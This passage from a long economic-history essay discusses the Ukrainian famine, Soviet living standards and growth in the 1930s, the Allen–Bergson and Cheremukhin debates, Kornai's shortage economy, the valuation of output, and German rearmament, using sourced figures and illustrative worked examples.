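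Ukrainians also died at higher rates outside Ukraine, and the pattern held across districts within the same province. It was absent in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian villages is unlikely to explain it. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas, with a gap of 18 percentage points between an entirely Ukrainian province and one without Ukrainians. One estimate is that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, and that biased grain procurement explains about half of the difference in death rates.

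The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from comparing places, as the Soviet Union did not record famine deaths by ethnicity. The equation also yields only about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates. The evidence that the state took more from Ukrainians is stronger than any inference about whether its leaders wanted them to die.

In *The Political Economy of Famine* (2020), Naumenko uses data for Ukraine to attribute at most 8.1 per cent of the excess deaths to weather and up to 52 per cent to collectivisation. These figures may be compatible with the later ones, because collectivisation was one of the policies that could have harmed Ukrainians more. The historian Mark Tauger rejects her calculations in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, saying that they rest on "invalid and incorrect evidence". Even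 so, the grain accounts alone make it difficult to treat the famine as a simple shortage of food.

### Did farming pay for industry?

The state clearly took grain from starving people, but it is much less clear whether this gave industry more resources than it would otherwise have had. In the late 1960s the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov added up what farming sold to the urban economy and what it bought in return, in constant 1928 prices. In 1928 farming sold goods worth 3.2 billion roubles and bought goods worth 4.0 billion. In 1932 it again sold 3.2 billion but bought about 4.7 billion. By this measure industry was subsidising farming, and the subsidy roughly doubled during collectivisation. The Western economists James Millar and Michael Ellman used Barsov's work to argue that the surplus Stalin hoped for had probably never appeared.

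This strange result had two main causes. Industry had to supply tractors to replace the dead horses, and food became so scarce that its free-market price rose thirtyfold between 1928 and 1932, compared with less than sevenfold for manufactured goods. Peasants who still had food to sell privately could charge townspeople high prices and spend the money on factory goods.

Peasants were not living better, however. In the figures Harrison reproduces, all the increase in agriculture's purchases came from investment goods such as tractors. Purchases of urban consumer goods fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.3 billion roubles. Barsov also left out village craftsmen, who by a later and rougher estimate sold farmers another 2.4 billion roubles' worth of consumer goods in 1928. Collectivisation soon wiped out most of these private trades. Another critic, the economist Alec Nove, doubted that anyone could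 measure such flows in the chaos of those years.

Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, accepts that farm prices rose relative to industrial ones but still thinks farming was a source of saving. He gives four reasons:

- The gap between what the state paid for food and what shops charged went to the state as turnover tax, which financed investment.
- Farm prices would have risen even further without the tax.
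- If food is valued at its retail price minus processing costs, farming becomes an important saver.
- In his simulations, an investment boom lowers peasants' incomes if farming is collectivised but not if NEP continues.

The measured contribution of peasants depends heavily on the prices used. In the steel mill example, the village sells grain for 5,000 roubles and buys cloth for 5,000, so the net flow seems to be zero even though the grain is feeding the builders. Allen's suggested method values the same grain at 17,000 roubles, which makes the village's contribution 12,000. But this method assumes that peasants bore the whole bread tax. Without the tax, bread might have become cheaper for townspeople, in which case they were the ones who paid it. Allen's simulations avoid this problem by comparing peasants' incomes under the two systems directly, though the result then depends on the accuracy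 of his model of the economy.

Workers bore a large part of the cost of industrialisation. Industrial workers' real wages fell by about half during the first five-year plan, and Goldman cites an earlier calculation by Harrison that put workers' share of the cost at about two-thirds. Families that had lived on one wage now needed two, so women took jobs, and the state got two workers for little more than it had once paid one. A Moscow textile worker complained: "First they steal from the workers. But we cannot work without eating."

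Harrison thinks the movement of people mattered more than the movement of goods. The number of wage earners almost doubled, from 11.9 million in 1929 to 22.6 million in 1933, and a great many of them were peasants leaving the villages. In Allen's simulations, collectivisation raises output in 1939 by only about 5 per cent, mainly by driving people off the land faster.

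## Did Soviet living standards fall in the 1930s, and did growth require it?

Economists agree that household consumption fell sharply as a share of Soviet output in the 1930s. The American economist Abram Bergson, cited by Gregory and Harrison, estimated that nearly 30 per cent of GNP moved from private consumption to investment and government purchases between 1928 and 1937. The investment rate doubled. Economists still disagree about whether consumption per head fell, because output per head grew fast enough to offset much or all of the decline in consumption's share.

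### Bergson and Chapman against Allen

In the early 1960s Bergson and another American economist, Janet Chapman, found that consumption per head fell slightly during the 1930s and that real wages fell steeply. On their figures, consumption did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s, according to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024). *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940* (Allen, 1998) estimates instead that consumption per head rose by 27 per cent between 1928 and 1937, though only townspeople and peasants who moved to the towns gained.

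One way to measure consumption is to divide household spending by a price index. This was difficult in the Soviet Union, where the same loaf could have a ration price, a higher shop price and a much higher price at the peasant market. Allen preferred to add up the quantities of food and goods produced, using output figures that had not been available to Bergson. But harvest figures are a poor guide to how much food people ate, and most of the criticism of Allen concerns how he inferred consumption from output.

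### How wages can fall while average consumption rises

Allen agrees that real wages fell in most urban and industrial jobs. Average consumption could still rise because so many people moved from poor villages to less poor towns. A made-up country of 100 people shows the effect:

| Group | Number of people | Consumption each, before | Consumption each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers who stay | 65 | 50 | 50 |
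| Villagers who move to town | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| People already in town | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| Average | | 60 | 64 |

Everyone who already lived in town loses a tenth of their consumption, and the villagers who stay gain nothing. Average consumption still rises by almost 7 per cent, because the 15 people who moved to town now consume 90 instead of 50.

The consumption gap between town and country was large enough for this to matter. Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, puts consumption per head outside farming at about 1.6 times the farm level in the late 1920s and up to 2.3 times in the 1930s.

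Consumption was also held up by second wages, which many families came to depend on. If wages fall by 30 per cent but the average family goes from one earner to one and a half, its income rises by 5 per cent.

The fall in wages looks especially bad when measured from 1928. *Russian Real Wages Before and After 1917* (Allen and Khaustova, 2017) compares workers' earnings with the cost of keeping a family of four on a very basic diet of mostly rye bread, plus some clothing, fuel and rent. By this measure, real wages almost doubled between 1913 and 1928, then fell back to their 1913 level by 1937.

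### What people ate

By Allen's calculation, the food available per person rose from about 2,500 calories a day in the late 1920s to 2,900 in the late 1930s. Soviet statisticians also asked families what they ate, and the results stayed in the archives for decades. The historian Julie Hessler put the figures for workers' families online in *Workers' annual per capita food consumption, in kg per year*:

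| Per person per year | 1928 | 1933 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals (kg) | 171 | 192 | 251 | 248 |
| Potatoes (kg) | 94 | 76 | 83 | 55 |
| Meat and fish (kg) | 62 | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| Milk and dairy (litres) | 74 | 19 | 36 | 32 |
| Eggs | 89 | 4 | 20 | 32 |

In 1937, a good year by the standards of the decade, workers' families ate less than half as much meat, fish and dairy produce as in 1928, and made up for it with bread. By a rough calculation, the extra cereals contained more calories than the missing meat, milk and eggs, so total calories could rise while the diet got much worse.

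Hessler describes the surveys' flaws in *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends*. People wrote down their spending after the fact, often in suspiciously round numbers, and the statisticians ignored servants, cab drivers, independent craftsmen and the unemployed. She still trusts the trends, because the flaws changed little over the period.

Evidence on workers' diets alone cannot refute Allen, because many of the workers of 1937 had been peasants in 1928, and their own diet may have improved even though the average worker's got worse. But the surveys of peasants don't support him either. Zhuravskaya and her co-authors cite a study that found the farm population ate 20 per cent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s.

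Wheatcroft (2009), in *The first 35 years of Soviet living standards*, argued that Allen had combined inflated Soviet harvest figures with pre-war figures that needed an upward correction of about 19 per cent. In a passage quoted at length on the blog Nintil, Wheatcroft wrote that if Allen were right, Russians would have eaten less in several ordinary years before the First World War than in the famine year of 1933. This is a serious problem for Allen's claim that people ate better under Stalin than under the tsars, but it matters less for his comparison of 1928 with 1937, because both years come after the switch from pre-war to Soviet figures.

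Ellman, whose objections Nintil also quotes, notes that Allen's account of the 1930s makes no allowance for food that rotted in the state's clumsy distribution system, which had replaced more efficient private trade. It also omits the bad harvest of 1936, after which secret police reports described malnutrition and deaths from hunger in early 1937. Davies and colleagues add that households' unspent cash and peasant-market prices both rose in the late 1930s, which suggests that goods in state shops were becoming scarcer.

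The surveys make it unlikely that people ate better on average in 1937 than in 1928. Total consumption may still have risen if people bought enough extra factory goods, such as cloth, but that depends on how many metres of cloth make up for a kilogram of meat.

### Housing, health and deaths

Housing does not explain the gap between Allen's and Bergson's estimates, because Allen took his housing figures from Bergson. But the housing shortage did reduce what people gained by moving to town. The state built far too few flats for the new wage earners, and many families lived in one room and shared a kitchen with their neighbours, or slept in factory barracks.

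Health improved more clearly than diet. Allen cites a reconstruction of the population in which life expectancy rose during the 1930s by three years for men and five for women. Wheatcroft finds that death rates trended downwards outside the famines, and that people grew slightly taller, though more slowly than before 1917 or after 1945. Allen attributes longer lives partly to better food supplies. But Wheatcroft finds that calorie intake fell along with death rates, so doctors, vaccines and cleaner water may explain more of the improvement.

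Averages per head also leave out the dead. If a famine kills people who were poorer than average, consumption per head can rise even if no survivor consumes more. The police executed about a million people for political reasons under Stalin, more than three-quarters of them in 1937 and 1938. Ellman objected to calling these years a time of high living standards.

### Why growth depends on the choice of prices

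When a country makes many more machines and slightly less food, its measured growth may be large or small, depending on how the statistician values machines relative to food. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who described it in 1947.

Suppose a country makes 10 machines and 100 sacks of grain. Some years later it makes 100 machines and 90 sacks. At first machines are scarce and cost 10 roubles each, while a sack of grain costs 1 rouble. By the end, a machine and a sack of grain cost 2 roubles each.

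| | Output before | Output after | Growth | Grain's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At early prices | 10 × 10 + 100 × 1 = 200 | 100 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 1,090 | 5.5 times | 50%, then 8% |
| At late prices | 10 × 2 + 100 × 2 = 220 | 100 × 2 + 90 × 2 = 380 | 1.7 times | 91%, then 47% |

Both calculations are correct. Industrialisation makes machines both cheaper and more plentiful, so valuing output at early prices gives the most weight to the goods whose output grew fastest. Soviet statisticians used 1926/27 prices for decades, which helped produce very high growth rates.

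If households in this country consume only the grain, their consumption falls by 10 per cent at either set of prices. But real households buy both food and factory goods, and Soviet factories turned out more goods while livestock farming collapsed, so the measured change in consumption also depends on which prices are used. Allen attributes part of his disagreement with Bergson to how each chose and combined prices.

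### Allen's simulations

Whether growth required low consumption depends on what the Soviet economy would have done under other policies. It clearly had room to grow. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, farming employed 87 per cent of workers but produced only 48 per cent of GDP in 1928. If output per worker in each sector had stayed the same, moving 10 per cent of all workers from farms to other jobs would have raised GDP by 34 per cent, though in practice new factory workers also need machines and training.

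Allen changes Soviet policies one at a time in an expanded version of Feldman's model, with about fifty equations. He starts with an economy that invests as the Soviet Union did in the 1920s, when 7 per cent of producer goods went back into making producer goods. Its firms face "hard budgets", meaning that they have to cover their costs, so they stop hiring when another worker would cost more than he produces. Allen then raises the 7 per cent to 23 per cent, the level of the mid-1930s. Next he introduces "soft budgets", under which the state gives firms output targets and enough credit to hire everyone available. Last, he replaces the grain market with compulsory deliveries.

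| Simulated economy | GDP in 1939 (billion roubles, 1937 prices) | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Old investment pattern, hard budgets | 240.6 | |
| Priority for heavy industry | 290.3 | 21% |
| Soft budgets as well | 348.3 | 20% |
| Collectivisation as well | 364.6 | 5% |

Actual GDP rose from 200.9 billion in 1928 to 344.9 billion in 1939. In the first simulated economy, GDP per head does not grow.

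In these simulations, giving priority to heavy industry does not hurt consumers for long. Allen (2001) reports in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* that reinvesting more producer goods in heavy industry raised consumption per head by 1940, as Feldman had hoped. Investment and consumption could both rise because millions of peasants had been producing almost nothing, so moving them into factories barely reduced food output. On this view, the Soviet Union could have industrialised quickly without making people poorer.

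The 5 per cent gain from collectivisation is the least reliable figure in the table. The full simulation overshoots actual GDP by almost 20 billion roubles, which is more than the 16 billion that collectivisation supposedly added. The gain also depends on an assumption about how readily peasants left the land. In the 1997 version of the model, if townspeople consume twice as much as farmers, 1.9 per cent of villagers leave each year under collectivisation but only 0.9 per cent under the NEP. Allen had no data on migration under the NEP when the gap in consumption was that wide, so he relied on his own judgement that village life would have been more bearable than under collectivisation. His results for consumption have also changed. In 2001 he reported that collectivisation left consumption slightly higher by 1939, but in his later summary he called it "downright counterproductive" for consumption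 per head.

### Would Russia have done better under the tsars' policies?

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, compared Stalin's economy with an imaginary one in which the tsarist economy continued. Their model has two sectors, farming and everything else. They measure how far each economy departed from a market without barriers, and call each departure a "wedge". For labour the formula is

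1 + τ = value of an extra worker in industry / value of an extra worker in farming

If an extra worker adds 300 roubles' worth of goods in a factory and 100 on a farm, τ is 2. In a market without barriers, people would keep moving to the factories until τ reached zero. Similar wedges measure barriers to moving capital between sectors and to saving. The economists calculated the average wedges for 1885–1913 and simulated a Russia that kept them after 1928 and whose productivity continued to grow at its tsarist rate.

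They express the results as changes in consumption that would leave people equally well off:

- **From 1928 to 1940**, Stalin's policies were as bad for people as losing 24 per cent of their consumption.
- **People born in 1940** gained the equivalent of about 16 per cent over their lifetimes, because capital and labour moved more freely than under the tsars.
- **An imaginary person who lives forever from 1928** lost 1 per cent, because the later gains almost cancelled out the early losses.

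The 24 per cent figure overstates the harm Stalin did. According to a footnote, 14 points of it come from the low stock of capital in 1928, which was mostly the result of war and revolution. Only about 10 points come from what happened afterwards. The gain for people born in 1940 is uncertain because the calculation assumes that the Second World War never happened and depends on guesses about later productivity. A loss of 1 per cent is too small to show whether the policies did more good than harm, even before counting the famine and the terror, which the model includes only through their effects on population and output.

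The published version, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2017), concentrates on the causes of industrialisation and attributes its slow pace under the tsars mainly to monopolies and barriers to new firms outside farming. Soviet planners removed much of this obstacle by ordering factories to produce more, but productivity suffered both in and outside farming. The article compares GDP per head, and the welfare percentages appear only in the earlier paper. According to the survey by Zhuravskaya and her co-authors, the article finds that Soviet GDP ended up close to the extrapolated tsarist trend, and that a tsarist economy without the monopolies would have done much better than Stalin's. Guriev helped write both the model and the survey, so the survey is not an independent check.

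### Why the two models disagree

In both models, most Soviet growth comes from moving people and capital from farms to factories. The models differ on how productivity would have changed without Stalin's policies. Allen ties technical progress to the amount of capital because new factories bring new methods, so in his simulations productivity rises more slowly when the economy invests less. In the model of Cheremukhin and colleagues, productivity would have kept rising at the tsarist rate however much Russia invested. Actual productivity fell by 19 per cent in farming between 1928 and 1932 and by 33 per cent elsewhere by 1933, so Stalin's policies look very damaging by comparison.

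The models also differ on spare labour. In Allen's model, hard budgets leave people unemployed, which makes soft budgets valuable. Cheremukhin and colleagues assume that everyone of working age has work, so their model leaves out any gain from the Soviet state creating jobs.

Allen doubts that tsarist growth could have continued, because over half of it came from farming and from transporting and selling grain, and world wheat prices collapsed between the wars. A later study by Korolev, which Zhuravskaya and her co-authors describe, gives him some support. Korolev used other countries' growth after 1917 to estimate how Russia would have developed without the revolution. He estimates that it would have grown steadily in the 1920s. His results for the 1930s vary with the method, but in most versions Russia would have been poorer than the Soviet Union actually was.

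The two sides are much closer on collectivisation. In Allen's simulations, keeping the NEP while investing heavily in industry would have produced almost as much GDP as collectivising did. Cheremukhin and colleagues find that people would have been about as well off under a continued NEP as under Stalin's policies if productivity had grown at the tsarist rate, and 20 per cent better off if it had grown as fast as Japan's.

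Harrison, in a review that Nintil quotes, doubts that Allen's combination of soft budgets and a free grain market was possible. The government had tried something like it in the late 1920s, and the grain procurement crisis followed. Harrison concludes that Stalin had to either slow industrialisation or take control of the peasants. If he is right, the alternative to collectivisation was slower investment, at least at first. Allen's 5 per cent would then understate the industrial growth lost by keeping the grain market.

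## When buyers do not choose, what steers production and what is the output worth?

Once the Soviet state controlled the grain as well as the factories, officials had to decide what the whole country would make. In a market economy, buyers decide much of this, because a factory that makes boots nobody wants loses money until it changes the boots or closes. Economists call this consumer sovereignty. Soviet production instead followed what Bergson called planners' preferences, the state's own ranking of goods.

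Bergson guessed that the investment plan would be the best guide to these preferences. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, compared the guess with the records of the Politburo, the party's top committee. He found only two targets that Stalin set consistently, the amount of grain to collect and the number of roubles to invest. The Politburo also discussed steel, peat, truck designs and vodka, but its instructions on these had little practical meaning. Even the investment target was vague, because nobody in the government seemed to know how much building the roubles bought.

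Gregory and Harrison (2005) conclude in *Allocation under Dictatorship* that Stalin tried to maximise the surplus, meaning output minus consumption. Household consumption was not one of the two targets, but he followed it closely because he feared that workers would stop working or revolt if it fell too low. Von Neumann's model similarly treats food as something production uses up.

### Balancing steel without prices

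To fit the targets together, planners used "material balances". For each important good, they listed where it would come from and who would receive it. A made-up balance for steel might begin like this:

| Sources | Million tonnes | Uses | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 95 | Machinery | 45 |
| Imports | 3 | Construction | 30 |
| Stocks | 2 | Arms | 20 |
| | | Consumer goods | 15 |
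| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **110** |

The planners are 10 million tonnes of steel short. They could order the mills to produce more, but extra steel requires extra coal, and coal mines need steel for rails and machinery. Each correction upsets other balances, including the one for steel.

Cutting somebody's allocation is quicker. Machinery and arms are priority sectors, so the factories that make beds and saucepans lose the 10 million tonnes. The shortfall is only 9 per cent of all the steel requested, but it takes away two-thirds of the steel for consumer goods. If a mill breaks down halfway through the year, the same factories are likely to lose steel again.

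This suggests that consumption should fall short of the plan nearly every year, but in Eastern Europe it often didn't. Portes (1986), in *The Theory and Measurement of Macroeconomic Disequilibrium in Centrally Planned Economies*, reports that consumption exceeded the plan in 10 of 19 years in Poland, 11 of 19 in Hungary and 15 of 24 in Czechoslovakia, counting from 1957. By then, in these countries at least, consumption was not simply what the other sectors left over. But a plan that gives households little is easier to exceed, and the totals don't show whether people found what they wanted in the shops.

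### Kornai's shortage economy

The Hungarian economist János Kornai thought that even careful planners would produce shortages, because of how a socialist state treats its firms. His argument runs as follows:

1. The state doesn't let firms fail. If a factory's costs exceed its income, the ministry finds a subsidy, a loan or a tax cut. Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint".
2. The manager expects to be rescued, so high prices do little to discourage him from buying. He mainly wants his factory to grow, and he asks for as much steel, labour and machinery as he can get.
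3. Other managers do the same. Money doesn't limit their demand, so they stop only when there is physically nothing left to buy.
4. Since the next delivery may not come, each manager hoards supplies. This makes the shortage worse and gives everyone else more reason to hoard.

Households have hard budgets, because nobody bails out a family that overspends. The shortage still reaches them because factories that make consumer goods can't get enough materials, and because other firms buy up goods meant for the shops. Kim (2000), in *Causes of repressed inflation in the Soviet consumer market*, calls the second problem the "siphoning effect".

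The archives support part of this account. Gregory and Harrison trace soft budgets to Stalin's industrialisation drive and his inability to commit himself to financial discipline. But they also found that managers constantly pushed for higher prices for their products, which would be surprising if money hardly mattered to them. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* treats soft budgets as a consequence of a deeper problem, the limits on what planners can know without markets.

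Popov (2020), in *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies*, rejects the idea that soft budgets were everywhere. He argues that they would have caused large deficits and high inflation, whereas the Soviet deficit in 1980–85 was only 1 or 2 per cent of GDP. In his view, the state taxed some industries to subsidise others, as many market economies do. This is a good argument against the idea that the whole economy lived beyond its means, but it is weaker against Kornai's account of managers, because a manager who expects a rescue has little reason to economise, even if the money comes from a profitable factory elsewhere.

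### Buying a pair of boots

Suppose a bookkeeper has 60 roubles and wants brown winter boots in size 38. The first shop has none, so she spends her lunch break searching. After work she sees a queue outside another shop and joins it without knowing what is on sale. Two hours later she reaches the counter, where the only boots left are black, in size 40, for 60 roubles.

She can buy them and wear thick socks, which Kornai called forced substitution. She can come back another day. Or she can give up and either spend the money on something she wants less, such as a tablecloth, or keep it. Money she keeps only because she can't find anything worth buying is forced saving.

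If a shopper cannot find brown boots in size 38 and takes black ones instead, the statistics record 60 roubles of consumption, exactly as if she had found the brown ones. They leave out the two hours she spent in the queue. The factory has sold its boots and met its target, so it has no reason to make more in size 38.

A shopper who gives up on finding goods may also work less, since overtime pay is little use when the shops are empty. Kornai denied that shortages reduced effort in this way. Portes suspected that they did, but thought the question should stay open until there was better evidence.

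### Were prices simply too low?

If the boots cost 150 roubles, the queue would probably disappear. The economist Stanisław Gomulka, whom Popov quotes, argued that high enough prices could have ended any shortage of consumer goods, even if firms had soft budgets. This is difficult to dispute, because households had hard budgets.

The government had reasons to keep prices low, especially for food. Kim found that retail price subsidies grew from 4 per cent of state budget spending in 1965 to 20 per cent in the late 1980s. The subsidies kept food cheap, but they left households with more money to spend on other scarce goods and enlarged the budget deficit.

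Concern for the poor doesn't explain why cars were scarce for decades. Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, suggest that officials created shortages in order to collect bribes. Profits went to the treasury, but a bribe stayed with whoever took it. If Q is the number of cars, P the official price and D(Q) the most that the last buyer would pay, the officials collect

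bribes = (D(Q) − P) × Q

Suppose D(Q) = 100 − Q and the official price is 20. With 80 cars there would be no queue and no bribes. The officials do best by making 40 cars and taking a bribe of 40 on each. If the government raises the official price to 40, they make only 30 cars, because they can now take less in bribes on each sale. Buyers want 60 at that price, so many still go without. Raising the price therefore reduces output and doesn't end the shortage, unless the state also enforces an output quota.

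Gregory and Harrison found no support in the archives for the claim that officials created the shortage economy to profit from it. But their survey ends with Stalin's death in 1953, so they can't rule out that later officials kept some shortages going for that reason.

Low prices explain the queue better than Kornai's theory does, but higher prices alone would not have given buyers control over production. At 150 roubles a pair, the shop might have boots in stock all day, but they could still all be black and size 40. The high price would encourage somebody in a market to make more boots, whereas in a planned economy the planners decided whether to make more.

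### How much money was left unspent?

If shortages were as severe as Kornai thought, we might expect households to have piled up money they couldn't spend. Portes and his colleague David Winter looked for evidence of this in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. They estimated separately how much households wanted to buy and how much was available, then calculated the probability that demand had exceeded supply in each year. They rejected the idea that overall demand had persistently exceeded supply between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. Excess supply was more common in three of the four countries, although they called this a very crude description of their results. Kornai called the conclusion "absurd".

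Portes also warned against treating large savings as proof of forced saving. A household that earns 1,000 roubles a year and always saves 5 per cent has savings worth 5 per cent of its yearly income after one year and 50 per cent after ten, though its behaviour hasn't changed. He added that people have little reason to keep earning money they never expect to be able to spend, unless they can't work less.

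Popov puts Soviet household saving at about 5 per cent of disposable income between 1970 and 1985. He thinks unspendable money built up only in the late 1980s, when the budget deficit reached 9 per cent of GDP. But Kim finds that demand for consumer goods already exceeded supply at official prices in earlier decades.

Low saving doesn't show that people could buy what they wanted, because a shopper who settles for second-best boots still spends the money. If most people settle in this way, an economy can have constant shortages and very little forced saving. Portes's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that there was a general surplus of money than against Kornai's description of shopping.

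### What buyers could still choose

Soviet households had little say in what factories made, but they could usually choose among the goods on sale or refuse to buy. Popov notes that unsold stocks of some goods built up while others were scarce. But a market firm that kept making unwanted coats would go bankrupt, whereas a Soviet factory could expect help.

People could also pay more for food at legal farm markets, where peasants sold what they grew on their own plots and prices followed supply and demand. Prices at these markets rose 2.4-fold relative to those in state shops between 1950 and 1985. Part of the increase probably reflects a widening gap in quality, as Popov points out, but the increase also suggests that many people would pay well above the state price for better food or a shorter wait.

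There was also an informal or "second" economy of private repairs, unlicensed trade and goods sold from the back of the shop. *Shortages and the informal economy in the Soviet republics, 1965–89* finds that shortages and informal trade reinforced each other. When a shop assistant sells boots to her friends, for example, fewer are left on the shelf, and other customers have more reason to look for a contact of their own.

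### What does a rouble of output measure?

In a market, someone who buys a coat for the price of two lamps presumably wants the coat at least as much as the two lamps. Economists can therefore use prices as a rough guide to how much buyers want things, though a rich person's wishes count for more than a poor person's. Where the state sets prices and goods run out, GDP adds up goods at prices that don't show how much people wanted them.

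Bergson distinguished between using an output figure to measure how well off people are and using it to measure how much the economy could produce if it used its resources differently. He concentrated on the second, which he called production potential. For this purpose goods should be valued by what they cost to make, so he took the turnover tax out of Soviet prices and added subsidies back. Economists call the result adjusted factor cost. Fuller versions also replace official profits with a standard interest charge on capital and add rent for land.

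The choice of prices makes a large difference to the consumption share. The shares below follow from the 1955 figures in Bergson (1972), in *The Comparative National Income of the USSR and the United States*:

| Soviet output valued in | Household consumption, % of GNP | Investment, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Actual roubles | 58 | 22 |
| Adjusted roubles | 51 | 26 |
| US dollars | 36 | 24 |

Taking out the tax lowers the consumption share by 7 percentage points, because the tax fell mostly on consumer goods. The share is lower still when measured in dollars, partly because Soviet teachers, doctors and soldiers are then valued at American pay, which makes services and defence a much larger part of the total.

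Adjusted factor cost helps show what the state gave up to get its machines. If a pair of boots costs 50 roubles to make and a lathe costs 1,000, each lathe uses as many resources as 20 pairs of boots. But the calculation would be the same if the boots were the wrong size and nobody wore them. The calculation also doesn't mean that a lathe factory could switch to making boots, which was Feldman's point about weaving looms and rolling mills.

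Bergson admitted that adjusted roubles were still "rather remote" from the costs economic theory calls for. Pfouts and Rosefielde (1995), in *Neoclassical Norms and the Valuation of National Product in the Soviet Union*, go further and argue that adjusted roubles can't adequately measure production potential. Removing a tax from a price doesn't help much if the state also set the wages and material prices used to calculate it.

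Even if costs could be measured perfectly, whether fast growth was a success would depend on whose preferences were used to judge it. *Tea Leaves and Productivity* (Rosefielde 2003) quotes Bergson as writing that, judged by consumers' preferences, rapid Soviet growth "must in some degree indicate economic waste". He meant growth that came from forcing people to save more than they wanted. Judged by the planners' preferences, the same growth could be a success, but only if they had used their resources well.

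### Are arms a product or a cost?

In 1937 Simon Kuznets, who drew up early official accounts of American national income, proposed subtracting spending on armaments from the total because he wanted it to measure what benefits people. Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle’s GDP* (2014) gives the economist Diane Coyle's explanation of why he lost the argument. With war approaching, the president needed a figure for everything the country could produce, and Kuznets's measure could have shown the economy shrinking as it rearmed.

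Figures in Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of War Output*, show how this could happen:

| United States, billion dollars | 1941 | 1942 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods for consumers | 77.7 | 85.1 | +10% |
| Net civilian investment | 13.0 | 0.1 | −99% |
| War output | 12.5 | 49.5 | +296% |
| **Total if arms are a final product** | **103.2** | **134.7** | **+31%** |
| **Total if arms are only a cost** | **90.7** | **85.2** | **−6%** |

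Before adjusting for inflation, the economy grew by nearly a third if arms are counted and shrank by 6 per cent if they are not. The price indexes in Kuznets's *National Product in World Wars I and II* (1945) suggest that real output including arms rose by about a tenth, while civilian output fell by roughly 15 per cent. Even these adjusted figures are uncertain, since Higgs argues in *Wartime Prosperity* that a wartime command economy cannot readily be compared with a peacetime one.

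By 1945 Kuznets no longer wanted to leave arms out completely. For the short period of a major war, he counted them in full, because the country was producing for two purposes. For longer periods he treated them like machines, which add to a country's capital when new and reduce it as they wear out. He illustrated this with a 30-year cycle in which the United States makes $349 billion worth of arms. Their net contribution to output over the cycle is zero by one method and $23 billion by another.

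This long-run approach seems the fairest for the Soviet Union too. Its people would have been worse off without weapons in 1941, but a tank was useful to them only if it protected something else they valued.

Kuznets also saw that the measure would have to change if a country's rulers had another goal. If they wanted above all to build up capital and catch up with richer countries, output should mean new capital plus any increase in the number and productivity of workers. Food would count only if it contributed to that increase. When he recalculated American net output for 1939 as if the economy existed only to make war, the figure fell from 72 billion dollars to about 14 billion, because it left out nearly everything that made life comfortable.

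### Measuring welfare without prices

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring people's bodies, food and time directly:

| Measure | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adult height | Food, illness and hard work during childhood | Adults' living standards, and children who died |
| Death rates | Famine, disease and dangerous conditions | Comfort and choice; vaccines can save lives while diets get worse |
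| Calories | Whether people have enough energy to live and work | Taste, vitamins and protein, waste, and the extra food that heavy work requires |
| Hours spent queuing | A cost of shopping that prices leave out | People who give up, and those who get goods at work or through friends |

The measures can conflict, as calories and death rates do in Wheatcroft's account of the Soviet 1930s. Heights take longest to change, because a child who went hungry in 1933 didn't become a short adult until around 1950.

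Queuing time is the easiest to combine with prices. Suppose a kilogram of meat costs 2 roubles and requires a wait of an hour and a half, and the buyer values her time at 1 rouble an hour. Her full cost is 3.50 roubles. If the state raises the price to 4 roubles and the queue disappears, the price has doubled, but her full cost has risen by only 14 per cent. The state collects the extra 2 roubles, whereas nobody gained from her wait. A pensioner with plenty of time and little money might still prefer the queue.

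## How much did war economies take from households?

Nazi Germany had price controls and food queues years before it went to war, so historians have used diets, death rates and children's heights to judge whether its people lived better or worse in the 1930s.

### German rearmament, 1933–39

When Hitler took power in January 1933, about 7.6 million Germans, close to a quarter of the labour force, had no work. Over the next six years his government increased military spending almost sixteenfold, according to figures in a student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019):

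| Germany, billion Reichsmarks | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 59 | 67 | 74 | 83 | 93 | 105 | 130 |
| Military spending | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 30.0 |
| Military share of GNP | 3% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 13% | 17% | 23% |

By comparison, Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, puts British defence spending in 1938 at 7 per cent of national income.

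German household consumption rose much more slowly than output. Baten and Wagner (2002), in *Autarchy, Market Disintegration, and Health*, calculate that real GDP grew by 55 per cent between 1933 and 1937 and private consumption by only 19 per cent. Consumption's share of GDP therefore fell by almost a quarter from its 1933 level. Households received at most about a third of the increase in output, and that upper limit assumes they had consumed everything Germany produced in 1933.

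People did not choose this by saving more. Households saved 7.0 per cent of their income on average in 1926–29, but between 2.5 and 5.6 per cent a year from 1933 to 1937, according to Spoerer and Streb (2013), in *Guns and Butter*. Higher interest rates might have encouraged saving, but the state was by far the largest debtor and did not want to pay them. It tried propaganda, which had little effect, and relied mainly on controls:

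- **Wages.** The state fixed many wage rates. Weekly pay rose because people worked longer, about 3.6 hours more a week in 1938 than in 1933.
- **Imports.** Officials restricted imported food and raw materials to save foreign currency. Margarine factories depended on imported vegetable oil, so the government made them mix in butter, which cost more than twice as much, and set up a whaling fleet to supply oil.
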